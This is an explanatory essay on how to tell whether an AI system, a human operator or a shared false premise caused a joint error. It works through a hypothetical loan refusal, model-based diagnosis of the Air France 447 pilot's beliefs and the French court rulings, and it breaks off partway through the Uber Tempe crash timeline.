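# How to tell whether the AI, the human or a shared assumption caused a joint error

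## The possible causes of a joint error, and why the outcome alone cannot identify them

Error attribution means finding which part or parts of a process caused a wrong result. This becomes difficult when a person and an AI system produced the result together. In a *decision loop*, each sees, uses or corrects what the other produces before anyone acts on it, as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside a model's findings, or a programmer approves changes that a coding agent proposes. A *joint error* is a wrong final conclusion or action by the pair. Engineers look for its cause to repair something, courts to settle a claim, and hospitals to prevent a recurrence. Their methods come from different fields and are not always designed to find the same thing.

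In a hypothetical case, a bank lends to anyone whose income is at least three times the repayments and who has no unpaid debts. An AI system reviews each application and shows a recommendation on screen to a clerk, who confirms or overrules it. A self-employed carpenter applies. The bank's record has three lines: the system's recommendation, "do not approve"; the clerk's response, "confirmed"; and the outcome, "refused". Months later it turns out that the carpenter met both conditions, so the refusal was wrong. At least four explanations of the error fit this record.

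- **Model error** is an output that is wrong given what the system received and what its designers meant it to do. The carpenter's income arrived in irregular amounts, and the system, which had the right bank statements, counted it as zero. Nothing on the clerk's screen gave a reason for doubt.
- **Human error** is a departure by the person from what the job required, given what that person could see. Suppose the designers built the system to recommend against anyone without a salary on file, and the bank left it to clerks to read the invoices of the self-employed. The system did its part. The clerk never opened the invoices.
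- **An interaction fault** arises from how the parts work together although each meets its own specification. For the designers, "do not approve" meant that the file held too little to approve and a person should look further. The clerks' manual, which another department wrote, told clerks to treat the same words as a finished refusal.
- **A shared assumption** is a premise that both sides relied on, so that neither could expose its falsity by checking the other. The credit file contained another man's unpaid debt. The system counted it, and the clerk, checking the recommendation against the same file, found the debt there and agreed.

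Real errors seldom have one clear cause. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, which involved an alarm system without any AI. The system detected the fire but sent the monitoring office the message "fire" with no exact location. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the building next door. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The failure can accurately be described as a guard's mistake or as a badly designed message. The paper sorts such failures under five headings: the AI components, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Most interaction faults fall under workflow or interface. The list has no separate heading for a premise that both sides took from the same source. This is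 a gap, because in such a case both sides may appear to have behaved correctly.

Medicine offers an example of this. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for reviewing clinical AI failures and tries it on five illustrative cases. In one, the label on a patient's pill bottle from outside the clinic gives a daily dose of methotrexate, a drug for which confusing daily with weekly dosing is a known hazard, and the AI tool relies on the label. A clinician who trusts the same label cannot catch the tool's mistake by comparing their answer with the tool's. The extent to which two checkers' errors coincide can be measured, as a later case shows. Mui and colleagues call it a "false choice" to attribute an event wholly to the AI or wholly to the clinician, and look instead for the points at which risk entered or spread.

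How a bank or hospital sets up the loop also matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents of "interaction failure", a broader term than "interaction fault" as defined above. It covers any breakdown between a person and an agent that harms the people using or encountering the agent, whether or not each part met its specification. They argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it completes between the points where a person is involved. If the bank's system sent out refusal letters by itself and gave the clerk a weekly list, the carpenter would receive a refusal based on the same mistake about his income before anyone had a chance to stop it.

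### Three questions in one

"What caused the error?" usually combines three questions: which part failed to do what it should have, which change would have prevented the error, and who should be held responsible. In the carpenter's case, each question can have a different answer.

In the version where the system counted irregular income as zero, the model departed from its specification. But the clerk's screen displayed only the recommendation. If it had also displayed the income figure, the clerk would probably have noticed a zero next to a working carpenter's name. Repairing the model would also have prevented the refusal, but the bank can change the screen this week, even though the screen had not departed from any specification. If a manager had read in a pilot report that the system mishandled the self-employed, and had put it into service anyway with ninety seconds per file, most people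 would want the manager to answer for the refusal. One could reply that the manager also departed from a standard and so belongs in the answer to the first question. That is fair, and it means that the answer depends on what the investigator counts as part of the system.

Negligence law already separates some of these questions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) borrows its structure for auditing groups of AI agents and reports separately which duties were in force, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. An audit can then find that a party breached a duty even though the breach changed nothing. If the clerk was required to open the invoices and did not, but the folder was empty because the scanner had failed, the clerk is at fault, but the breach did not cause the error.

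*Blame*, the judgment that a party should answer for an error, depends on what the party knew and could do as well as on what it caused. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern adds that courts may care more about what the doctor should have known. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. On this account an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear moral or legal duties, since it has no choice about how it acts and no legal system treats it as a person. If this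 is right, a review can identify the model as the source of a departure but not as the party that should answer for the error. Mui and colleagues want reviews to avoid blame but keep accountability, so each review ends with a corrective action and a named owner for it, who need not be the person who erred.

### The "but for" test

By the standard test for the question about prevention, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test relies on a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of torts (civil wrongs). The test fails in two well-known ways, and both can arise when a person and a machine are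 each at fault.

Halpern's running example of a forest fire can illustrate both. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, then F = min(L, M), where F, L and M stand for the fire, the lightning and the match, and each is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Removing either source prevents the fire, so each passes the test. If the wood is dry and one source is enough, then F = max(L, M). Removing one source leaves the other to start the fire, so neither passes. Halpern counts only this second version as a problem for the test.

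Both structures are possible at the bank. In the first, the system counts the applicant's income as zero, and the clerk could correct this by opening the invoices but doesn't. In the second, clerks have no invoices to open, so the system's mistake is enough to get the application rejected. The clerk has also independently entered the application under a type of loan closed to the self-employed, which is enough by itself to get it rejected.

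| | Both faults present | Only the model's fault removed | Only the clerk's fault removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults needed | Refusal | Loan | Loan | Loan |
| Either fault enough | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Loan |

The column for what actually happened is the same in both rows, so an investigator who knows of the refusal, or even of both faults, cannot tell which row applies without knowing how the faults combine. In the upper row, both faults count as causes under the test, which gives no way to choose between them. Other conditions also count, such as the bank's purchase of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more remote example: oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. In the lower row, the model's vendor and the clerk can each truthfully say that correcting their own fault would have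 changed nothing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures among AI agents, treats this as a central problem, since the "but for" effect of each agent is near zero when agents duplicate one another.

Lawyers fix this problem with the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which counts a condition as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. Under this test, each of the carpenter's two faults is a cause. But each is also a cause in the upper row, so the revised test no longer distinguishes the rows. Distinguishing them requires formal degrees of responsibility, which a later case uses.

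Now suppose the check on loan types runs only overnight, and the clerk confirmed the system's refusal in the afternoon. The wrong loan type had no effect, because the refusal had already happened. Neither fault counts as a cause under the "but for" test, as before, although this time only one of them had any effect. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and their usual example is a fire that burns down a house just before a second fire reaches it.

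The but-for test is also vague about what to put in place of the thing removed, which matters a good deal for AI. If a defendant destroyed a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowned, one has to decide whether to imagine a preserver ready to hand or one that heavy seas had wrecked anyway. Similarly, "but for the AI system" may mean a clerk with no recommendation, a clerk with a correct one, or a clerk with an older scoring program, and the carpenter might get his loan in only one of the three cases.

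### When each side's input depends on the other

In a loop, where the system and the clerk each act on the other's output, the two faults are often not separate. Suppose the system flags the carpenter's income, the clerk sees the flag and types "income unverified" into the file, and the system scores the file again with that note and returns a worse result. The clerk's note was wrong, but the clerk would not have written it without the flag, and the second score would have been milder without the note.

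Chiodo and colleagues argue that each human input changes what the AI does next, each query from the AI changes how the person sees the task, and even a full log may not reveal where the failure arose. What looks like human error can therefore be caused by the AI. They discuss an incident in April 2025 in which two men allegedly got firearms past an AI scanner backed by a manual search at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The initial explanation offered was human error in the search, but Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a scanner with many false alarms may have tired the searchers and made them lose trust in it. This is conjecture, but people tend not to consider such explanations once they have labelled an incident "human error".

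When the model's and the clerk's decisions are coupled, there are also two ways to run the counterfactual. One can change the model's flag and keep the clerk's note as it was, or change the flag and let the clerk respond to it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that in a sequence of decisions, changing an earlier action puts the later party in conditions that never arose, so its actual choice is no longer very informative. *HANSARD* lets every other agent react and compensate. Both procedures are legitimate, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same clerk.

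In the extreme case, the human contributes nothing to the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered lenders who relied on a credit agency's score. Chiodo and colleagues read the ruling to mean that a lender's decision counted as solely automated if the person involved considered no other data about creditworthiness. A record with a clerk's confirmation may therefore appear to show two decision-makers when there was only one.

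The best-known form of this dependence is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes an older definition in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, calls the two forms of the bias commission and omission errors. A commission error is following wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the clerk confirms the refusal even though the invoices are open on the desk. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the credit file contains two different dates of birth, no warning appears, and the clerk does not notice.

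The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The bias is therefore hard to assign to just one of the four explanations, because the lapse is the clerk's but the design of the screen helped produce it. One lapse also does not establish the bias, because the clerk might have made the same mistake without the machine.

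### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Logs are the natural place to start. Mui and colleagues would preserve the input, the output, the user's role, the model version, the state of the interface and any audit records. At the bank, these could show whether the clerk opened the invoices and how "do not approve" appeared on the screen, which would help considerably to distinguish human error from an interaction fault. Where such records are missing, they count the gap as a weakness that may need correcting. Even when logs exist, Du and Chen point out that records made for debugging do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order entries were made, or whether any are missing. *TempoBench* (2025), a test of causal reasoning in language models, adds that incident reports and agent records describe what happened next but omit what the system emitted at each step, so an analyst may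 answer a different counterfactual from the one intended.

A comparison group can show how the system's advice affects clerks' errors, which a single record can't. If some clerks, chosen at random, handle files with the advice and others handle the same files without it, the difference in their errors measures the advice's average effect. It doesn't establish whether this clerk would have granted this loan without the advice.

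Checking the log and testing clerks without the advice can both fail to reveal a shared assumption. The log will show the system and the clerk each doing their job, and clerks without the advice will still read another man's debt as the carpenter's. Somebody has to get evidence that depends on neither the system nor the clerk, in this case by calling the lender to whom the carpenter supposedly owes money.

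A *replay* runs the AI system again from a chosen point in the recorded episode, with or without a change to its input. If the system received the same file with the income in regular monthly amounts, a changed recommendation would point to the irregular payments. The bank must have kept the records needed for a replay, which *HANSARD* lists as the random seed and sampling settings, the exact model version and every response from outside tools. Du and Chen get exact replays only when the operator controls all of these. For a model hosted by a vendor, they use many repeated runs and a statistical estimate instead. The clerk's decision can't be replayed, because the clerk remembers the case and now knows how it turned out. The bank therefore has to estimate what the clerk would have done under different conditions by studying other clerks working on similar files.

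## Air France 447: diagnosing a crew's mistaken belief by logic

An investigator cannot rerun a pilot's decision but can work out which beliefs would have made it sensible. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its crew failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. All three pilots died, but the flight recorders preserved their words, their control inputs and many of the instrument readings. The autopilot, warnings and displays followed fixed rules written by engineers and were not AI in the present sense. The crash still poses a puzzle that also arises with AI advice, because a trained person disregarded a correct warning and may have followed a misleading display.

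### The accident

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air-accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the flight second by second. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up. In little more than a minute the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In a stall the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot repeatedly raised it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

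The computer scientists Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues report in *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process* (2021) that a stall alarm sounded more than 75 times. The alarm was correct but confusing. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was by then falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot later did the right thing and pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the alarm came back. Meanwhile the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, at times indicated raising the nose.

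The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably feared the opposite danger, overspeed. He reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as a pilot would when flying too fast, but he also applied maximum thrust, which fits a stall. The report gives several reasons for the confusion. Pilots wrongly associate vibration with overspeed. Two brief activations of the stall alarm at the start may have made it less credible. He may also have shared the common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, without fully realising that the protections behind that belief had been lost along with the speed readings. Most of these reasons are tentative, but a logical method can at least list the possible combinations systematically and check that each one accounts for what the pilot did.

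### Diagnosis from a description of normal behaviour

The method, *model-based diagnosis*, began as a way to find faults in machines. It infers which parts are faulty from a description of how the system should behave and observations that contradict that description. Raymond Reiter set it out in 1987, and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams did so separately the same year. *Challenges for Model-Based Diagnosis* (Pill and de Kleer, 2024) gives the standard definitions.

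The analyst starts with a system description, which states how each component *c* behaves if it is not abnormal, written ¬AB(*c*) ⇒ normal behaviour. The analyst then adds the observations and the assumption ¬AB(*c*) for every component. If these statements together are contradictory, at least one of the assumptions is false. The analyst does not need to list in advance how components can fail.

A **conflict** is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the observations. A **diagnosis** is a set of components that would remove the contradiction if they were abnormal and all the others were normal. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also a diagnosis. A diagnosis must contain at least one member of every conflict, because otherwise the contradiction would remain. A set that contains at least one member of every conflict is called a **hitting set**, and the minimal diagnoses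 are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

The carpenter's loan shows how this works when one of the "components" is a premise. In the version with a shared assumption, his credit file contained another man's debt. The description has three sentences:

- If the model is normal, it recommends approval whenever the file shows that the applicant meets the bank's conditions.
- If the human is normal, the clerk overrules a refusal whenever the file shows this.
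- If the premise is true, the file shows the applicant's real circumstances.

The observations are that the carpenter met the conditions, the system recommended refusal, and the clerk confirmed it. If the model is normal and the premise is true, the file shows that he meets the conditions and the system recommends approval. It recommended refusal, so {model, premise} is a conflict. The same reasoning about the clerk shows that {human, premise} is a conflict. The pair {model, human} is not a conflict, because both can be normal if the file is wrong.

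There are two minimal ways to hit both conflicts. One is {premise} alone, which belongs to each. The other is {model, human}, which takes one member from each. Logic goes no further than this, but fault rates can rank the two. Suppose the premise is false for 2% of files, the model errs on 10% and the clerk errs on 10%, all independently:

| Diagnosis | Calculation | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
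| {premise} | 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.0162 | 62% |
| {model, human} | 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.0098 | 38% |

The false premise comes out ahead although it is the rarest of the three faults, because the rival explanation needs two faults at once. (Combinations with a superfluous fault, such as a false premise and a faulty model together, would raise the probability of a false premise to 67%.)

The ranking would reverse if the premise were false for only 1% of files, with about 45% for the premise and 55% for the pair. Independence matters even more, because automation bias makes a clerk likelier to err when the system has erred. Suppose the clerk still errs on 10% of files overall, but on half of those where the model errs. Both then err on 5% of files and neither errs on 85%. The weights become 0.0170 for the premise and 0.0490 for the pair, or 26% and 74%. A bank that knew only the separate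 error rates of its software and its staff would get the ranking wrong.

If the analyst doesn't think to list the file's accuracy as a premise and instead writes it into the description as a fixed fact, the first contradiction involves only the model and the second only the clerk. The conflicts are then {model} and {human}, and the only minimal diagnosis is {model, human}, which means both were at fault. No choice of fault rates can change this, because there is no other candidate to compare. The bank might then retrain the system and discipline the clerk, but still refuse the next applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts.

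Pill and de Kleer describe the same problem in hardware. A resistor overheats and destroys a nearby capacitor. If the description of the hardware doesn't include heat passing between them, the diagnosis will probably be a faulty capacitor, and its replacement will fail too. They list a "wrong (hidden) assumption" among the ways a description can fall short, and say the field has no concrete way to express how far to trust a description.

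The observations matter as much as the description. If nobody at the bank ever learns that the carpenter has no debts, the record contains no contradiction, so there is nothing to diagnose.

### From components to a pilot's beliefs

Fouillard and colleagues model a pilot's reasoning instead of a system's components. Their model contains his initial beliefs, what he could observe at each moment, the rules he reasons with, his goals and the actions he took. They assume that he acted consistently with what he believed at the time. If a recorded action contradicts the beliefs, observations and rules available to him, he must have disregarded something, and they look for what it could have been.

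The tool for this is the *minimal correction set*: a set of statements whose removal restores consistency, and none of which can be put back without recreating the contradiction. In the paper's example, someone believes that it is raining, that it is cold, and that rain and cold together mean snow, but then observes that there is no snow. Giving up any one of these four statements removes the contradiction. Giving up both the rain and the cold also removes it, but is not minimal because either one could be kept. A minimal correction set is a minimal diagnosis made of beliefs, observations and rules. The analyst can exempt some statements from removal. Here the pilot's action is exempt because it certainly happened, and so is the model's rule that an aircraft cannot be in a stall and in overspeed at once.

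The model of flight 447 gives the pilot seven rules. Vibration or the stall alarm means a stall. Acceleration means overspeed, and so does a rapid loss of height if there is no stall. Pulling the stick corrects overspeed, and pushing it corrects a stall. The last rule is to pull when the flight director indicates it. Fouillard and colleagues reduce the flight to four moments. The right-hand column of the table gives one of the explanations their program found.

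| Moment | What the pilot could observe | Action | What he disregards in this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vibration, stall alarm, acceleration | Pull | The alarm, and the rule that vibration means a stall |
| 2 | No vibration, alarm or acceleration; loss of height; flight director indicates pull | Pull | The rule that pulling cures overspeed |
| 3 | The same | Push | The flight director |
| 4 | The alarm again; loss of height; flight director indicates pull | Pull | The rule that the alarm means a stall |

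At each moment, the program adds the observations and corrects any contradiction, then adds the action and the goals and corrects again. Most contradictions can be corrected in more than one way, so the results form a tree. With an average of 2.34 branches at each of eight corrections, the tree has 903 complete paths. Each path, or scenario, is a consistent history of what the pilot may have believed.

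To separate plausible scenarios from implausible ones, Fouillard and colleagues translate four known cognitive biases into logical patterns:

- *Attention bias*: the pilot holds on to an observation that clashes with one of his goals, such as a sign of overspeed, and drops another observation from the same moment.
- *Overconfidence*: he drops an observation because it contradicts his own prediction.
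- *Commitment bias*: he repeats an action that has not worked and drops the rule that it should have worked.
- *Confirmation bias*: faced with conflicting evidence, he keeps what supports his existing belief and discards either the rest or the rule that gives the rest its meaning.

They treat a scenario that fits such patterns as more plausible than one that does not, which gives a rough ranking without numbers. They sort the 903 scenarios by hand into three families and describe examples from each, but do not count how many fall into each.

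The first family of scenarios matches three factors that Fouillard and colleagues take from the BEA's report: the pilot associated vibration with high speed, selective attention weakened his perception of the alarm, and the flight director strengthened his view that the alarm was irrelevant. The scenario in the table belongs to this family. It also suggests a commitment bias, which they do not find in the report, at the second moment, when he pulls again although pulling has not helped. In another scenario of this family, he still holds the rule about pulling at that moment. He ignores the loss of height, which fits overconfidence, and recognises only at the third moment that pulling is not working.

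Scenarios in the second family differ from those three factors but could still explain the crash. In one, the pilot attends to the acceleration, disregards the vibration, and has never learned to connect the alarm with a stall. At the fourth moment he has nothing left to disregard and does not know what to do. Fouillard and colleagues find support for this scenario in the BEA's remark that pilots had little exposure to stalls and the stall alarm in recurrent training, and in the words "we don't understand a thing" from the cockpit recording. In another scenario, he does not know the procedure for recovering from a stall.

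The difference between these families matters for prevention, even though the pilot would have pulled the stick in either case. A pilot who knows what the alarm means but fails to take it in may need a better alarm, while one who has never learned to connect it with a stall needs training.

The third family of scenarios is absurd. In one, the pilot discards, at the first moment, every rule that would let him recognise a stall or an overspeed from the vibration, the alarm or the acceleration. His first pull on the stick would then have been random, which is hardly credible in a professional. The scenario is still a proper minimal correction, and we can rule it out only by using what we know about pilots.

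### Separating the kinds of error

A correction set shows what the pilot disregarded but not why. If it contains the alarm, he may have failed to notice it, or he may have noticed it and preferred a contrary reading. To separate such cases, the algorithm in a second paper by Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, *An incremental diagnosis algorithm of human erroneous decision making* (2023), adds the information in four stages and makes corrections after each one, so that every correction belongs to a particular kind of error.

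The example is a simplified moment from the flight. The pilot has felt vibration but has noticed neither an alarm nor acceleration. Then he can observe both, and he pulls the stick. Under the rules, an alarm or vibration means a stall, acceleration means overspeed, stall and overspeed cannot occur together, and a pilot pulls the stick only if there is no stall.

1. *Preference between pieces of information.* The program adds the new observations and the rules, without the action. The alarm implies a stall and the acceleration implies overspeed, which cannot both hold. One possible correction is to drop the acceleration: the pilot believes the alarm.
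2. *Attention and reasoning.* The program adds the action. The alarm still implies a stall, but pulling requires that there be none. One correction is to drop the rule linking the alarm to a stall: he hears the alarm and draws the wrong conclusion from it.
3. *Changes in the world.* The program sets the action aside and adds the default that everything stays as it was. There was no alarm before and there is one now, so the default for the alarm has to go. This is ordinary updating, and no error.
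4. *Memory.* The program puts the action back. By default the vibration continues, which implies a stall and again conflicts with pulling. One correction is to drop that default: the pilot believes without any reason that the vibration has stopped, perhaps because he has forgotten it.

This path contains a choice between two signals, a faulty inference, and a possible lapse of memory. An analyst given the same items as one undivided set could not tell these three apart. Other choices at each stage lead to other paths.

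Correcting in stages also produces explanations that the one-step method misses. In a still smaller example, the one-step method finds four diagnoses, and the incremental algorithm finds these and four more. In one of the additional diagnoses, the pilot dismisses the acceleration because he prefers the alarm, and then refuses to infer a stall from the alarm. He had no logical need to dismiss the acceleration, because under the rules of that example it counted against a stall and so supported pulling. Someone under stress might well dismiss it anyway, so requiring diagnoses to be minimal, which is sensible for circuits, can be too strict for people. Fouillard and colleagues prove that their algorithm never loses a minimal diagnosis, but it produces a longer list. Their complete model of the crash yields over 9,000 scenarios, which they call "overwhelming for a human expert".

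### How far to trust the diagnosis

The recorded actions are compatible with all 903 or 9,000 scenarios, so they can't establish the cause of the error on their own. The analyst has to use the bias patterns to choose among the scenarios. But closely related biases are hard to tell apart in the logic, according to the 2021 paper, which also mentions a catalogue of 151 biases in the scientific literature. As an analyst turns more of these into patterns, more scenarios will fit at least one, and a fit will be weaker evidence that a scenario is the right one.

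The results also depend on the analyst's starting assumptions. In the model, the pilot observes an abrupt acceleration at the first moment, which makes overspeed a reasonable conclusion. According to the BEA, the flight recorder shows a sharp fall in speed on both of the displays it recorded, from about 275 knots to 60 on the left one. It did not record the display on the right, where the pilot flying sat. He may have seen or felt something that suggested acceleration, but the model takes this as given, and an analyst who left it out would get a different tree.

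The model also treats the crew as one person. Fouillard and colleagues cite "selective attention" from the BEA's report, but in the English edition the phrase refers to the other copilot, who was anxiously waiting for the captain to return. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably did perceive the alarm, since this would explain why he applied maximum thrust. A scenario in which one pilot ignores the alarm and pulls the stick may therefore match the report only by combining two people. It also can't represent their communication, though the other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent.

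For joint errors, the most serious limitation is that the program diagnoses only the operator and treats the instrument readings as observations. It can infer that the pilot disregarded the flight director, but not that the flight director was misleading. The third moment in the table shows this. Pushing the stick is the only correct action of the four, yet it is the one the program can explain only by assuming that the pilot disregarded the flight director or the rule to follow it. When he follows the flight director by pulling at the second and fourth moments, the program treats this as needing no explanation. In a decision loop with an AI adviser, a model built this way would record every departure from the advice but miss every case where the human was wrong to follow it.

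One could repair this by giving each instrument its own "not abnormal" assumption, as in the bank example. But then the analyst has to decide whether it is normal for an alarm to fall silent when the speed readings become invalid. If its designers intended the silence, the alarm was working, and the fault lay in the interaction between the alarm and a frightened pilot.

### Faults that belong to no single part

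Standard model-based diagnosis has trouble with interaction faults even in simple circuits. Kuhn and de Kleer's *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an interaction fault. Most likely, deploying a leg caused a spike in a touch sensor, the software registered the spike as a landing, and the spacecraft shut off its thrust about 40 metres above the surface.

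Their worked example is a circuit of three gates in a row. Gate A outputs 1 if its inputs *a* and *b* are both 1. Gate B outputs 1 if it receives 1 from A and 1 from a further input, *c*. Gate C reverses what it receives from B. Unknown to the analyst, A and C do not work properly together, perhaps because each is slightly slow and the delays add up. The analyst runs four tests:

| Test | Gates in use | Expected | Observed |
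|---|---|---|---|
| Set *a*, *b* and *c* to 1, read the final output | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| Set A's inputs to 1, read A | A | 1 | 1 |
| Set B's inputs to 1, read B | B | 1 | 1 |
| Set C's input to 1, read C | C | 0 | 0 |

After the first test, any of the gates could be faulty. Each of the other tests clears one gate, provided that faults do not come and go. Together they clear every gate, even though the circuit gave the wrong output, so the standard method reaches a contradiction and produces no diagnosis.

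Kuhn and de Kleer solve this by allowing for sets of components that are abnormal together, such as A and C, as well as single abnormal components. Two rules limit which sets can be blamed. First, a set can be abnormal only if every smaller set within it is normal. Second, a test result can be attributed to an interaction only among components that the test used, so a failure in a test of A alone would still mean that A itself is abnormal. Given all four test results, the smallest diagnoses are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. These include the true fault, but more tests are needed to identify it. If A and B then passed a test together, and B and C did too, {A, C} would be the smallest remaining diagnosis.

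The analyst does not need to know in advance how the components might interfere with each other. However, the number of possible interactions grows quickly, from four with three components to more than a million with twenty. Kuhn and de Kleer therefore introduce these interactions only when simpler possibilities have failed.

For flight 447, the extension would allow the diagnosis {pilot, stall alarm}. Under this diagnosis, the alarm worked as designed, and when it sounded again after the pilot pushed the stick, he reasonably took that as a sign that pushing was wrong. Establishing this would require clearing the pilot and the alarm separately, but a test that is enough to clear a logic gate is not enough to clear a person. The BEA notes that pilots who practised the approach to a stall in a simulator expected the warning and had prepared their response. They practised at about 10,000 feet,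 where the margin before the alarm is wider than at cruising altitude. A pilot could pass that test and still fail when startled at night at 35,000 feet.

### What the courts decided

The BEA investigates only to improve safety, and it states in its report that it does not intend to apportion blame. The report lists the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall among the events that led to the accident. The French criminal courts had to decide whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. For a conviction, prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash, according to The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*.

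On 17 April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. The judge found four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). The case failed because "no certain causal link" to the accident could be proven, according to the court's ruling as quoted in DW's *France* (2023).

The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to its summary of the judgment (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible for the crash".

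The court's list of the companies' faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026), implies that the pilots made a mistake, although these words could suggest otherwise. Airbus had not provided a message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds, which would have allowed the crew to react as they should. Nor had it introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It had also underestimated the seriousness of probe failures and been slow to inform airlines. Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had not taken seriously enough the repeated icing incidents they reported in 2008 and 2009. The court concludes that the lack of information prevented the pilots from reacting properly, which implies that they did not react properly.

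In the court's account, the companies' negligence therefore led to the crew's error, which in turn led to the crash. Both were causes under the "but for" test, since on this account either better preparation or a correct reaction would have saved the aircraft. The defence argued that the pilots' faults alone had caused the accident and so broke the causal chain. The court rejected this and found that each of the companies' faults had contributed in an indirect but certain way. For blame, it matters that the companies knew about the earlier incidents and had years, or at least months, to act on them, while the pilots had a few minutes, with contradictory instruments and little relevant training.

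The two courts agreed that the companies had been negligent. They disagreed about whether the crew would have acted differently with better training and information, which depends on what the pilots believed. If the pilot flying had never learned to connect the alarm with a stall, training could well have saved the flight. If he knew the connection but was too overloaded to register the alarm, it is less clear that another message on another screen would have helped. Fouillard and colleagues' scenarios include both possibilities, but their logic does not determine which is correct.

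Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) points out that the conviction contradicts both the acquittal and the investigating judges' 2019 dismissal of the case, and wants the legal questions reviewed. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

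## The Uber test-car crash: how the choice of root-cause method shapes the answer

Investigators of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had recordings of what the self-driving test car's software detected and planned, and of where its operator was looking, whereas the investigators of flight 447 had to infer what the pilot believed. The last seconds are largely undisputed, but investigators have listed the operator, the company, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona among the causes. Who appears in an analysis, and how prominently, depends partly on the *root-cause method*, the structured procedure for tracing an accident back to the conditions that produced it.

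### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system did all the driving along a mapped route, and an employee in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

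| Seconds before impact | What the system made of Herzberg | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle | The car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, moving along the next lane | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now expect to see her |
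| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The system detects an emergency but holds back its braking |
| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Still in the car's path | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
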